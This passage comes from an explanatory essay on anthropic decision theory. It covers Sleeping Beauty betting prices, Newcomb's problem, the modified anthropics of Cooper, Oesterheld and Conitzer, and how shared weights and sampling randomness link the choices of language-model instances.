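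Even for additive games, Conitzer does not think the proof settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if on Sunday she would have preferred a different policy.

### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of worlds, the agent's goals and the connections between agents' choices. For the ticket, Beauty asks on Sunday which policy would best serve her goals and commits to it. If the experimenters created her for the experiment, so that she had no Sunday, she should make the same choice, because the missing Sunday doesn't change her options or their consequences.

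The price then depends on what she values, as we saw with totals and averages. Armstrong also considers an average that includes Ω other people who take no part. The break-even price is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 with no others, about 0.65 with ten, and close to 2/3 with very many. Bystanders such as the ants have a similar effect on credences under Self Sampling.

Selfish agents bring back identity across worlds. Armstrong imagines two people who are identical except that their names are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, with an equal chance for each, and on tails, both do. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about that particular person, heads costs her nothing when Snow White is the one who exists. Her expected gain from a policy of buying is

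1/4 × (−p) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2 − 3p/4,

so she pays up to 2/3. If instead she counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same psychology, she pays only up to 1/2. An agent may therefore need to track an individual from one world to another in order to know what she *wants*, even if no rule for her credences requires it. Armstrong himself would start from an agent's preferences and derive a useful notion of identity from them.

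To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for identical agents with the ticket, but "we will choose differently" is not, because both would reason from it to the same choice. An agent following his theory accepts any self-confirming linking that the other agent would also accept, then maximises expected utility on that basis.

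Suppose each instance has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a ticket at 0.05 more than its face value. The instances can still rely on choosing alike at prices below 2/3 or above about 0.72. Between those prices, assuming agreement could lead one to buy and the other to refuse. When agents differ in more important ways, they may also have to agree on how to divide the gains, which Armstrong leaves open.

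### Adjusting beliefs to fit the best policy

Others keep causal decision theory and change the self-locating beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a visible 1,000 dollars behind. Causal reasoners take both, since their choice can't affect what is already in the box. But suppose the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, and the agent gives equal credence to being that copy. Leaving the 1,000 dollars then has a causal advantage of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or 499,500 dollars. (A developer can do this to a language model by running a prompt once to predict its answer and then again for real.)

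Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether this approach extends to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, whether or not anyone runs a copy of her. If this dependence is differentiable, so that small changes in her policy have proportionally small effects, they can always construct self-locating beliefs under which causal reasoning permits the policy that is best beforehand.

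It may permit other policies too. In one of their examples, a woman chooses how often to cooperate with a twin who reasons much as she does. With the adjusted beliefs, causal reasoning permits her to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, the best policy, but also with probability of about 0.36, the worst. Each policy is acceptable to an agent who already expects to follow it.

The result can fail when a tiny change in policy can cause an abrupt change elsewhere. In some of these cases, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner. "Reasonable" here means, roughly, that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Cooper and colleagues also assume that agents who randomise do so independently, which would be false of two instances that share a random seed.

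Infinitely many sets of adjusted beliefs permit the same policies, so the agent's choices can't show which set is correct.

### What credences are for

An instance can use anthropic decision theory to choose which ticket to buy, but a user may only want to know how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Scoring the instance's answers for accuracy does not avoid the earlier difficulty. If we penalise each answer by the square of its error, the best answer is 2/3 when we add the penalties across all instances, and 1/2 when we average them within each world.

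An agent also needs credences to learn, and choosing them so that they produce good bets can interfere with learning. Paul Christiano describes a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that 100 instances with the same context each use one to check a mathematical statement that they consider 50 per cent likely. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. It seems obvious that an instance that sees "true" should become 99 per cent confident in the statement. But if it reasons evidentially and cares about all the instances' winnings, it also considers that 99 instances win the bet if the statement is true and only one loses if it is false, so it will bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1. To bring the odds back to 99 to 1, its credence would have to stay at 50 per cent after it sees the calculator's answer.

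Christiano concludes that evidential reasoners should not update in such cases. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues instead that they should keep the natural credence and accept the consequences. On this view, epistemic principles are enough to justify a belief, whatever bets it leads to. Otherwise, someone unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust her beliefs about a coin to match that uncertainty, and someone who stopped caring about her copies would have to adjust hers too.

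The essay also answers Briggs's Dutch book. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bets, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, then on waking she should take the bet that is best by her present beliefs, because Sunday's point of view is no longer hers. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* similarly defends causal reasoners who lose money in some betting arrangements, arguing that a Dutch book should reveal an inconsistency in the agent's values and that these arrangements don't.

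This defends Beauty's beliefs well but her choices less well. She can foresee on Sunday that she will want to take a bet that completes a sure loss. If she needs a commitment to stop herself, she has a reason to doubt the way she will choose, even if her credences are sound.

Refusing to update does not guarantee good bets either. The essay describes ten people and a fair coin. On heads, one person chosen at random wears a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. Suppose everyone in red is offered a deal that pays 5 on heads and costs 1 on tails. Someone in red who keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 will accept if she thinks the others' choices are unrelated to hers. But before the toss, a plan to accept when in red gave each person a 1/20 chance of winning 5 and a 1/2 chance of paying 1, for an expected loss of 0.25. If she had updated to a credence of 10/11 in tails, she would have refused.

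### How closely shared weights link choices

How closely the choices of a language model's instances are linked depends on how the model produces text. If two instances have the same weights and context and the developer has removed all randomness, they will choose alike unless small numerical differences between machines change the result. With the usual randomness, they have the same probability of buying but make separate draws. If that probability is 70 per cent, both will buy in only 49 per cent of cases. Once an instance knows the probability, it learns nothing more about the other instance from its own purchase.

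If it doesn't know the probability, its choice is some evidence. Suppose that it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its buying then raises the chance that the other instance buys from 1/3 to 2/3. Call this increase r, so here r = 1/3, while r is 1 for identical choices and 0 for unrelated ones. To break even at 2/3 when total winnings count, an evidential reasoner needs a credence in tails of

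2 / (3 + r),

which is 1/2 when r is 1, 0.6 when r is 1/3, and 2/3 when r is 0. It would be very odd for a credence about a coin to depend on how much randomness a developer allows in a model's choice of words. A causal reasoner with a credence of 2/3 gets the right price whatever r is, which is a practical advantage of that pairing.

When instances have different contexts, their shared weights are weaker evidence that their choices are linked, because a small change in wording or a different persona can change a model's answer. Developers can measure this by running the model many times on each context. Even a strong link doesn't settle whose winnings matter. Two instances that serve rival customers may choose alike without either having any reason to count the other's gains.

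A developer could find out a model's credence by using Conitzer's idea of a short-sighted Beauty, who gets her reward at once and cares about nothing else. An instance that cares only about its own immediate winnings has no reason to count the other instance's ticket, so it should pay up to its credence in tails, whether that is 2/3 or 1/2. The highest price it will pay would then show what it believes about the coin, but not whether that belief is rational.
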